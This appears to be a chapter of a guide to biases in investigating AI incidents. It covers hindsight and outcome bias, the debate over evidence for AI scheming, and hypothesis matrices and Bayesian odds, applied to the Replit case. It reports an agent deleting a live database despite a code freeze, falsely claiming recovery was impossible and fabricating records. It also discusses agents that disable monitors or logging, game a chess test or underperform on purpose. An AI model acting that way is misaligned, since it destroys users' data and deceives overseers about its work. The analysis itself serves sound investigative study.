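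Experts are also prone to outcome bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Making the injury permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised it by 28.

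*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) added a version with no outcome, which helps to show whether bad outcomes lower ratings or good outcomes raise them. The study tested 191 Dutch doctors on four cases. The table shows the share who called the care adequate in the three cases where the outcome made a difference.

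| Case, with the quality of care its designers intended | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The ending affected doctors' judgments mostly by lowering their view of good care when it was bad and raising their view of poor care when it was good. In the fourth case, a headache that had been treated excellently, the ending made no difference. The estimates are rough because only about a third of the doctors saw each version, but they suggest that people can judge a careless decision too leniently when it turns out well, as well as judge a sensible one too harshly when it turns out badly.

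When an agent works around a permission error to finish its job, its user may call it resourceful if the workaround succeeds but reckless if it wipes a database, even though the agent did the same thing with the same information. To guard against this, investigators could write an account of the run that stops just before the damage and ask colleagues who don't know what happened next to judge the agent's choice.

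It is less certain that a worse result makes people see a worse motive. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes an attempt to repeat an experiment in which chance outcomes had changed how ethical a decision seemed, but the main analysis did not find the effect. Rating a decision as poor is also different from inferring that somebody meant harm, so evidence about the first judgement doesn't automatically apply to the second.

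### Arguing for what did not happen

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which people decided whether a city had been negligent in failing to prepare for a flood. Of those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. In another group, who were also told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did.

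Making people argue for the other outcomes works better. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then stated the probability they would have given each one. Fewer showed hindsight bias if they had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right, but some still did.

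In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have ended differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that no other ending had been likely. An investigator who favours one explanation would therefore probably do better to write a serious case for two or three rivals than to fill in a long list of them. The matrix that intelligence analysts use to compare hypotheses is a more formal version of this remedy.

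### Why a good story persuades

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story from the evidence and choose the verdict that fits it, rather than weighing the evidence piece by piece. In an experiment from *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), mock jurors heard evidence from a murder trial. Each side's evidence came either in the order of the events or witness by witness, as in court.

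| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Chose guilty of murder |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

All four groups heard the same evidence, but changing its order moved the share of guilty verdicts by as much as 47 percentage points.

The records of an AI incident usually make some explanations easier to tell as a story than others. A transcript of the agent's run already presents events in order, and the agent's reasoning text seems to show a character with a plan. The evidence of a misconfigured permission may be scattered over settings files and old tickets. This makes explanations based on motive more persuasive, whether or not they are true. A company's own report can have the opposite effect if it traces the configuration error from start to finish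 but covers the model's choices in one line. A fair comparison requires writing both accounts in the same form.

Stories also gain credibility from details that ought to cost them some. The probability that two claims are both true can never exceed the probability that one of them is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break this rule, and called the error the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but its average estimate was 0.47%, compared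 with 0.14%. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine.

Suppose somebody claims that the agent that deleted its monitoring code recognised the monitor, saw it as a threat to a long-term goal, decided to remove it, and worded its report to hide the reason. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole account has about a 41% chance of being true. The same arithmetic applies to reassuring accounts. The claim that the agent misread a comment, took the monitor for unused code, forgot an instruction and then described its work carelessly also has four steps.

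This arithmetic applies to details that the storyteller adds. But every explanation must account for a detail that investigators find in the log, and an explanation that predicted it gains support. Tversky and Kahneman found that the fallacy became much rarer when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted a description. Investigators can likewise ask how many out of 100 incidents with this log would have the proposed cause.

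### Reading character into behaviour

People tend to attribute others' actions too much to character and too little to circumstances. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had been assigned a side, they thought those who wrote for Castro liked him more than those who wrote against him did. Lee Ross later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error. Readers of AI tests may be in a similar position, since in many tests the instructions assign a goal, the model pursues it, and readers conclude that the model wanted it.

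People see characters even in moving shapes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. People are far more likely to see an AI agent this way because it writes in the first person and gives reasons.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that such habits have affected research on AI scheming. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The researchers often raised the apes like children, recorded the most impressive signs and did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance.

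Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language. When he later recorded and counted all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers, he found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Terrace also proposed a more mundane explanation, that the animals kept signing until they got what they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published.

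Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a well-known story about GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

Many of the studies also lack a suitable comparison. Perfect behaviour is a poor baseline, because random variation alone will produce some lapses. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. In another study, models deliberately gave wrong answers after researchers told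 them to, which may show only that they follow instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues' most useful suggestion for incidents is to change the cover story. When a model is told both to finish its task and to shut down, its wavering looks like self-preservation. They propose a version in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result mostly reflects conflicting instructions. Gerson and Aditya applied a related check when they rewrote a test to make its materials clear, and the low scores that had looked deliberate almost disappeared.

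Summerfield and colleagues also warn that safety researchers are a close-knit group with sincere fears about AI, which could lead them to over-interpret what they see. They leave open the possibility that models can scheme, and they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies, welcomed the paper and accepted much of it, but disagreed about when controls are necessary. He argued that researchers badly need controls when estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in practice, because they can produce almost any behaviour by instructing the model to show it. In his view, one clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated, and a single failure disproves a general claim, such as that a model always follows its rules.

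Hubinger also defended Anthropic's experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. Summerfield and colleagues had written that its designers "admit" in supplementary material that the scenario left the model few other options. He replied that Anthropic had prominently presented the work as a stress test, not as a picture of normal use.

The sharpest disagreement was over words like "wants" and "pretends". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, and argue that we learn little about how an actor behaves off stage from their willingness to play a gangster. Hubinger thinks the comparison supports using such words, because if a model plays characters that have beliefs and desires, it makes sense to describe those characters that way. He thinks the default assistant character matters most because it is the one people usually deal with. A commenter added that strategic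 deception can't be defined without mental states, since it means trying to make somebody believe something the deceiver doesn't believe.

Hubinger's distinction settles part of the dispute for incident investigators. A real escape disproves the claim that a model never escapes, even without a control condition. But the claim that it escaped because it seeks power is about the model's general tendencies, and both sides agree that such claims need controls. Real incidents also avoid one of the paper's objections, because nobody wrote the situation to provoke the behaviour. Hubinger's position on language is reasonable as long as words like "wanted" lead to predictions and don't just make the story more vivid.

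### How warnings become normal

Organisations can also learn to read too little into an incident. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had seen gas damage to such rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage.

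The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) traced how this damage became acceptable in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. After a worrying finding, engineers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, acknowledged and studied the risk. They found an explanation and a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and returned, which seemed to confirm their analysis. They judged later damage against what they had already accepted instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

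In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules, and the warnings they received were mixed, weak or routine. She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, because the worst leak so far had followed the coldest launch. But a warm-weather launch had leaked too, and they could not prove their case. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, criticised the earlier reasoning about safety margins. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, and they could not treat the erosion as evidence of safety.

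NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing. The specifications did not allow foam to come loose, but investigators found that it had on 65 of the 79 flights for which they had images.

Innocent explanations of AI incidents can accumulate in the same way. A company sees an agent bypass a restriction, investigates, blames excessive persistence and adds a monitor. This explanation may be correct every time. But staff may come to expect agents to bypass restrictions, so the next case will seem to need no investigation, even if it has a different cause. One defence is to keep a written record of the original expectation and every departure from it, including those that have been explained.

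People study Challenger because it ended in disaster, but many engineering programmes accept small departures from a design without a disaster following. Vaughan's history therefore shows how normalisation can happen but not how often it ends badly. Knowing the outcome may also make the O-ring warnings seem more obvious than they were at the time, an effect Fischhoff found in his students.

An experiment suggests that near misses don't lead people to change risky practices because they look like successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to assess a fictional manager who had cut corners on a spacecraft. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission failed. People may likewise treat an AI agent caught just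 before it does damage as proof that the safeguards work.

### Who gains from a harmless explanation

A developer has an interest in finding that its model was confused. Confusion suggests a cheap repair and a product customers can keep using, whereas deception may require a report under California's SB 53. This interest can affect the judgment of people who are trying to be honest. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same file from a motorcycle accident lawsuit. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn money by correctly predicting the judge's award. The plaintiffs still predicted larger awards than the defendants. The gap was much smaller when people learned their roles only after reading the file, so having a side seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

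*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer paid for them. This gives a sense of how large the bias could be when AI companies explain their own incidents, though the figure can't be applied to them directly. AI companies often have more control than a drug sponsor does, because they hold the logs and the model and employ the staff who were present.

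People can also benefit from an alarming explanation. A frightening account brings attention to the researchers who publish it and can make a company's model look powerful. An explanation may still be true when the person giving it benefits from it, but it is more convincing from somebody who would have preferred a different one, or from outsiders who had access to the full record.

### What researchers have shown in investigators

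Most of these findings come from other settings. The classic studies of hindsight, outcomes and attribution used students, and the studies of stories used mock jurors. The anaesthetists in Caplan's study and the doctors in Plaum's are closer to incident investigators because they judged work in their own field, but they read short written cases and could not ask for more evidence.

*Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of Caplan's co-authors, on a study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same real malpractice claims. They agreed fairly well overall about whether the care had been appropriate, but only slightly when the injury was temporary. They may have agreed more about permanent injuries because they shared a tendency to condemn care after a severe outcome. Two experts who agree about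 a serious AI incident may likewise share a bias.

In *Investigating Industrial Investigation* (MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay, 2013), professional incident investigators and students worked through a simulated industrial accident. Information about the safety history of a worker or a piece of equipment biased their judgements, and they generally leaned towards human causes. The professionals investigated with more sophistication than the students. Teaching people about tunnel vision reduced the bias, a more encouraging result than the flood experiment's.

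Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with people who investigate AI incidents. Even the direction of the bias is hard to predict, because an investigator could treat an AI agent as either the worker or the equipment.

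## Comparing hypotheses in a matrix, and whether it works

In his 1890 essay *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that scientists grow fond of their own explanations, as parents do of their children, and then notice mostly what supports them. He advised scientists to develop every reasonable explanation alongside one another. He also expected some explanations to be true at the same time. He gave the example of the Great Lakes basins, which rivers, glaciers and movements of the Earth's crust might all have helped to form.

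The physicist John Platt turned this into a routine in *Strong Inference* (1964). Researchers list the alternatives, devise an experiment that will rule out at least one of them whatever the result, run it, and repeat with those that remain. Incident investigators often can't run such an experiment, at least at first. They have to work with the surviving records, some of which may be misleading.

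Intelligence analysts have the same problem, and the CIA officer Richards Heuer designed a method for them called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute published by the CIA, he turned to analytic methods in 1975, when he feared that the dispute over Yuri Nosenko had ended his prospects in operations. Nosenko was a Soviet defector whom some CIA officers suspected of being a plant sent to deceive them. The method reached a wide audience through *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles he had mostly written for colleagues between 1978 and 1986.

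### The eight steps

The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, divides it into eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
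4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Reach a tentative ranking by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Work out which few items the ranking depends on, and what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the winner.
8. Say in advance what new observations would change the conclusion.

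Heuer considered the third step the most important and the least natural. People usually take their favourite hypothesis and look for evidence that fits it. Working along a row forces them to check whether each item fits the rivals too. An item that fits them all has little diagnostic value, however striking it is. Heuer's example is a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little help in working out which illness it is.

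This is also why the method concentrates on evidence against a hypothesis. It is easy to find many facts that fit a reasonable explanation, but most of them will fit other explanations too. A fact that clearly conflicts with an explanation is rarer and can be enough to reject it. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it therefore ranks first, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

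Heuer made an exception for missing evidence. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer thought the analysts had confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. If India was hiding its preparations well, the analysts could not have expected to see any. Similarly, if a model hides its aims well, investigators cannot expect to see evidence of them. Heuer did allow analysts to reject deception as an explanation once they had searched for it systematically and found nothing.

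Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe how analysts now usually do the scoring. They rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. Suppose that five items have these ratings:

| Hypothesis | Ratings | Sum of negative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

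B ranks first under this rule, although four of the five items strongly fit A and only one fits B at all. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but most questions in intelligence analysis are about particular events, and one inconsistent fact seldom refutes an explanation of such an event.

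### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes the software users describe. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes an interview-based article about the case, says he had been working with the agent for nine days and kept the app and its database of business contacts on Replit. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

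The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. He tried the rollback and it worked. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025). When he pressed it about the deletion, it replied that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, Tom's Hardware reported.

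Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted data from the live ("production") database, and that this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. AI Investigations, an open collection of case files and guides, lists the incident as having no published investigation and adds that the agent fabricated records.

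A matrix needs a single question, and here it is why the agent issued the command that deleted the data. The missing separation between databases doesn't answer that question, so it belongs with the evidence and not among the hypotheses. There are at least five possible answers:

- Lost instruction: the agent no longer took account of the freeze when it acted.
- Mistaken effect: it remembered the freeze but thought the command was harmless or would affect only test data.
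- Knowing override: it knew that the command broke the freeze and ran it to fix or finish something.
- Hidden aim: it wanted the data gone for a reason it concealed from Lemkin.
- Tool fault: it asked for something harmless, and a faulty tool turned this into a deletion.

In the table below, C means the item is consistent with the hypothesis, and −1 means the item counts weakly against it. No item deserves −2. The scores are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them.

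| Evidence | Lost instruction | Mistaken effect | Knowing override | Hidden aim | Tool fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin had declared a freeze and asked to see changes first | C | C | C | C | C |
| An agent in development could reach the live database | C | C | C | C | C |
| The agent wrongly said that the data could not be restored | C | C | C | C | C |
| Replit's documentation said that a rollback covers database changes | C | C | C | C | C |
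| The agent fabricated records | C | C | C | C | C |
| When pressed, the agent said it had run commands without permission | C | C | C | −1 | −1 |
| Masad blamed the agent's access and did not mention a faulty tool | C | C | C | C | −1 |
| The public record shows nothing that the agent gained or finished by deleting the data | C | C | −1 | −1 | C |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The method therefore ranks a lost instruction and a mistaken effect tied for first, and a hidden aim and a tool fault tied for last. But five of the eight items of evidence, including the two that made the story famous, don't distinguish between the hypotheses.

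An agent could have made the false statement about the rollback after any of the five kinds of deletion, even though it sounds like a cover-up. Language models often state wrong things confidently, and many systems can restore a program's code without restoring its database, so the agent may have guessed. The Stack pointed out that Replit's "quick start" documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes, so the answer was available, but we don't know whether the agent had looked it up. The statement would also have been a strange way to hide the deletion, since it made the damage sound permanent. It makes more sense as a lie if the agent wanted to stop Lemkin from recovering the data, but there is no other sign of that.

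Still, a score of C in every column slightly understates the evidence against the agent. False statements and fabricated records are more likely if the agent had a hidden aim than if an instruction was lost. The usual rule leaves out this difference because neither item contradicts the innocent explanations. The next section describes how to keep it by estimating how probable each item is under each hypothesis.

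The ranking also depends on two weak rows. AI Investigations advises treating an agent's statements about itself as artifacts, not testimony, and an agent accused of breaking a rule may apologise whether or not the accusation is right. If we remove the apology row, the last three hypotheses tie at −1. The last row is weak because nobody outside Replit has seen enough to know what the agent was trying to do. If we remove both rows, four hypotheses tie at zero, and the only remaining evidence against a tool fault is that the chief executive didn't mention one.

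So the public evidence doesn't establish why the agent deleted the data. The matrix is more useful for showing which records would.

| Missing record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Everything the model was given just before the command | Whether the freeze was still in front of it. If not, a lost instruction becomes much more likely |
| The exact command and the tool's response | Whether the tool did what the agent asked, and whether the agent named the live database |
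| The agent's reasoning before the command | Whether it mentioned the freeze, expected to lose data, or was trying to repair something |
| Its actions before it said that a rollback was impossible | Whether it had checked the documentation, tried a rollback or simply guessed |
| The time and contents of each fabricated record | Whether the records hid the deletion or came from an earlier problem |

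AI Investigations reports that no standard way exists to preserve this evidence. According to documentation quoted in The Stack, a Replit rollback also reverts the agent's conversation context. Recovering the data may therefore have erased some of the evidence about why it was lost, unless somebody copied the session first.

### Does the method work?

ACH became popular long before anyone tested it properly. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured techniques, and ACH is among the best known. Official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend it, though Mandel and colleagues note that the American one calls it highly effective without citing evidence.

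*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the first experiments, which Paul Lehner and the same colleagues republished in 2008. The experiment used a real case, the April 1989 gun turret explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy considered whether a crewman had rammed the powder in too hard, whether friction had caused a spark, or whether the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others. Nobody has settled which explanation is correct.

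The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three hypotheses after each round. Twelve of them learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The early evidence favoured the ramming and sabotage explanations, and later evidence counted against both.

People usually recognised when evidence contradicted what they believed, but they gave it less weight than evidence that supported it. ACH reduced this bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. This result is tentative because the study split just 24 people by both training and experience.

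Mandel and colleagues then tested 50 British intelligence analysts, who had worked in the job for 14 months on average. A random half took their organisation's ACH course first and used the method on the task. The rest took the course afterwards. All had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 features was in it, such as being employed or speaking a certain language. These figures made it possible to calculate the correct probabilities, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% if the features were independent within each tribe.

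| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have been wrong by 33 points on average, so neither group did well. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but it gives no sign that ACH makes them more accurate either. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which evidence was useful (last row), but this did not help them reach better probabilities. In the control group, those who judged usefulness well also tended to be more accurate.

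What the same 50 analysts wrote down helps to explain the result. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, found that only 5 of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen also counted evidence in favour. Only 3 of the 25 used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 in the control group. ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with, which may be why most of the trained analysts left out the tribes' sizes.

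Nine of the 25 trained analysts also reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. About a third of each group picked the right tribe. Dhami and colleagues' findings come from the same experiment as Mandel and colleagues', so the two papers don't count as separate confirmations.

Real intelligence work is very different from a puzzle with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates a less precise task. Using phrases like "highly likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability, the participants had to decide whether graffiti in six cases was the work of a gang member or a street artist. They first stated what probability they attached to each phrase, which made it possible to check whether their later judgements were consistent with it. People who used ACH were no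 more consistent than people who used no technique, and they also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither side.

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts, using a disguised case from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. Order matters for AI incidents too, because a dramatic screenshot often comes out days before the company's account. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis, found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere, which gives some reason to expect them among incident investigators.

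The results are fairly consistent for such a small literature. One experiment found less bias among novices, several found no benefit, and some found signs of harm. However, many of the papers share authors who are openly critical of the method, and no experiment has used AI incidents.

### Rescaling and averaging

Two simple calculations improved the British analysts' estimates more than ACH did. The first adjusts each person's probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. Taking five points off each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%. Across all 50 analysts, this adjustment cut the average error from 23 points to 15.

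Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the analysts' original error. Most of the benefit came from combining two or three people's answers. Some of it came simply from removing extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved their ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not.

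Using ACH first may weaken this benefit. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, in which people judged the probabilities both before and after using ACH. The averages of the judgments made before ACH were more accurate than the averages of those made after, and the difference grew with the size of the group.

Three investigators of an AI incident could therefore each write down their probabilities before discussing the case, then rescale and average them. Averaging cancels only errors that differ between people, so it won't remove a bias all three share.

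### Four defects

The matrix can only rank the hypotheses someone has listed. Heuer warned that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so he wanted a varied group to draw up the list. In the Replit matrix, "hidden aim" covers everything from sabotage to a wish to remove evidence of earlier bad work. The agent also said it "panicked", so it may have been attempting a clumsy repair, which could belong in either the mistaken effect or the knowing override column. Splitting or merging such columns can change the ranking without any new evidence.

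It is also easy to count the same evidence twice, and ACH doesn't explain how to handle items that depend on each other. In Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people who used ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so more when the overlap was more obvious. Much of the press coverage of Replit goes back to Lemkin's posts and screenshots, so five articles that quote the agent's apology are still one piece of evidence. Similarly, the row about the documentation mostly confirms that the rollback statement was false. If the documentation and rollback rows had both counted against a hypothesis, it would have lost two points for nearly a single fact.

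The scoring is coarse enough to reverse a result. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. They differ only in how bad an item must be to deserve −2:

| Analyst | Total for A | Total for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives −2 readily | −5 | −6 | A |
| In between | −5 | −5 | Tie |
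| Gives −2 reluctantly | −5 | −3 | B |

The most serious difficulty with using ACH for AI incidents is that it assumes exactly one hypothesis is right, when several explanations can be true together, as Chamberlin expected. If "no separation between the databases" had been a column in the Replit matrix, no evidence in the matrix would have counted against it, and a reader might have concluded that the agent's behaviour didn't matter. Keeping each matrix to one question avoids this mistake.

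The agent may also have deleted the data by accident and then lied about the rollback to hide how badly it had failed. None of the five columns covers that combination. The false statement needs its own matrix, with hypotheses such as ignorance, guessing and deception. Otherwise an analyst may treat a lie told after the deletion as evidence of a motive for the deletion.

### What defenders say

Supporters of ACH say that experiments with invented tribes are too artificial, because real analysts seldom have complete evidence or precise percentages. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was unrealistic, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. Karvetski and Mandel's graffiti cases also partly answer the objection.

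It has more force for the list of hypotheses. Everyone in the tribe experiment received the four hypotheses, and nearly everyone in both groups wrote down all four. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed, which may be its main value when a company has already settled on one explanation.

Another defence is that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities. Mandel and colleagues also found that the correlation between the analysts' ranking and the correct one averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, a difference too small to mean anything.

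A defender could also fairly say that analysts who ignored the rules were not really using ACH as written. But these analysts had just finished a course in it and had instructions to follow every step, and investigators under pressure after an incident are unlikely to follow it more closely. The rule they mostly ignored discards supporting evidence, so some of them may have had good reason to ignore it.

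Heuer wrote that no procedure guarantees a correct answer and that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. He did promise an audit trail, so that people who disagree can find the exact item on which they differ. The experiments on individual accuracy don't test that benefit. Dhami and colleagues note that there is little evidence for it so far, and nine of their trained analysts gave a conclusion different from the one their audit trail led to.

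The best experimental support for ACH is that it made analysts much better at telling useful evidence from useless evidence. Investigators need that skill early, when they are deciding which logs to preserve and what to ask the developer for. They can use a matrix for this and still ignore its totals when they judge how likely each explanation is.

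## How far a piece of evidence should shift the odds

The Replit matrix could not show that an agent with a hidden aim is more likely to fabricate records than one that has lost an instruction. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, expresses such differences as numbers. Unlike ACH, it also accounts for how common each explanation was to begin with.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probabilities of two explanations. If A is half as likely as B, the odds of A against B are 1 to 2. For a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

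P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(A) / P(B) is the prior odds, the odds before considering this evidence. P(E | A) / P(E | B) is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, on the left. If A and B are the only possibilities, odds of *a* to *b* mean that A has a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

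It is easy to confuse P(E | A), the probability of the evidence given an explanation, with P(A | E), the probability of the explanation given the evidence. An agent that wants to escape monitoring will probably delete its monitor if it can, but it doesn't follow that an agent that deletes its monitor probably wants to escape monitoring.

Here is an invented example. A company finds that its coding agent has switched off a logging tool. From experience, investigators put the odds of deliberate evasion against a mundane cause at 1 to 50. They then learn two more things:

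| Evidence | Probability if evasion | Probability if mundane | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does it again after a clear instruction not to | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| The agent leaves it out of its report | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |

Multiplying odds of 1 to 50 by 6 and then by 10 gives 60 to 50. Together, the two items raise the probability of evasion from about 2% to about 55%, though neither comes close to proving it alone.

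The same method applies to the records Replit's agent fabricated. If an agent with a hidden aim would fabricate records 60% of the time, and one that had lost an instruction would do so 30% of the time, the fabrication doubles the odds of a hidden aim over a lost instruction. Odds of 1 to 100 would rise only to 2 to 100, so leaving this difference out of the matrix matters little in this case.

### When two pieces of evidence overlap

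Multiplying the two ratios in the logging example is correct only if, under each explanation, the first item doesn't change how likely the second is. Otherwise, the second ratio must be calculated with the first item taken as given. It then compares how often, under each explanation, an agent that has already repeated the act would leave it out of its report.

Suppose the agent repeated the act because it had lost track of the instruction, and so didn't know it had done anything worth mentioning. If such agents fail to mention the act 25% of the time instead of 5%, the second ratio falls from 10 to 2. The odds of evasion become 12 to 50, a probability of about 19%. Evasion is no longer the likelier explanation, even though the investigators have the same two facts as before.

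The 5% figure may be too low even without any overlap. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems often oversell their work and play down or fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. If so, agents that are not evading anything often leave problems out of their reports, and an omission is weak evidence of evasion.

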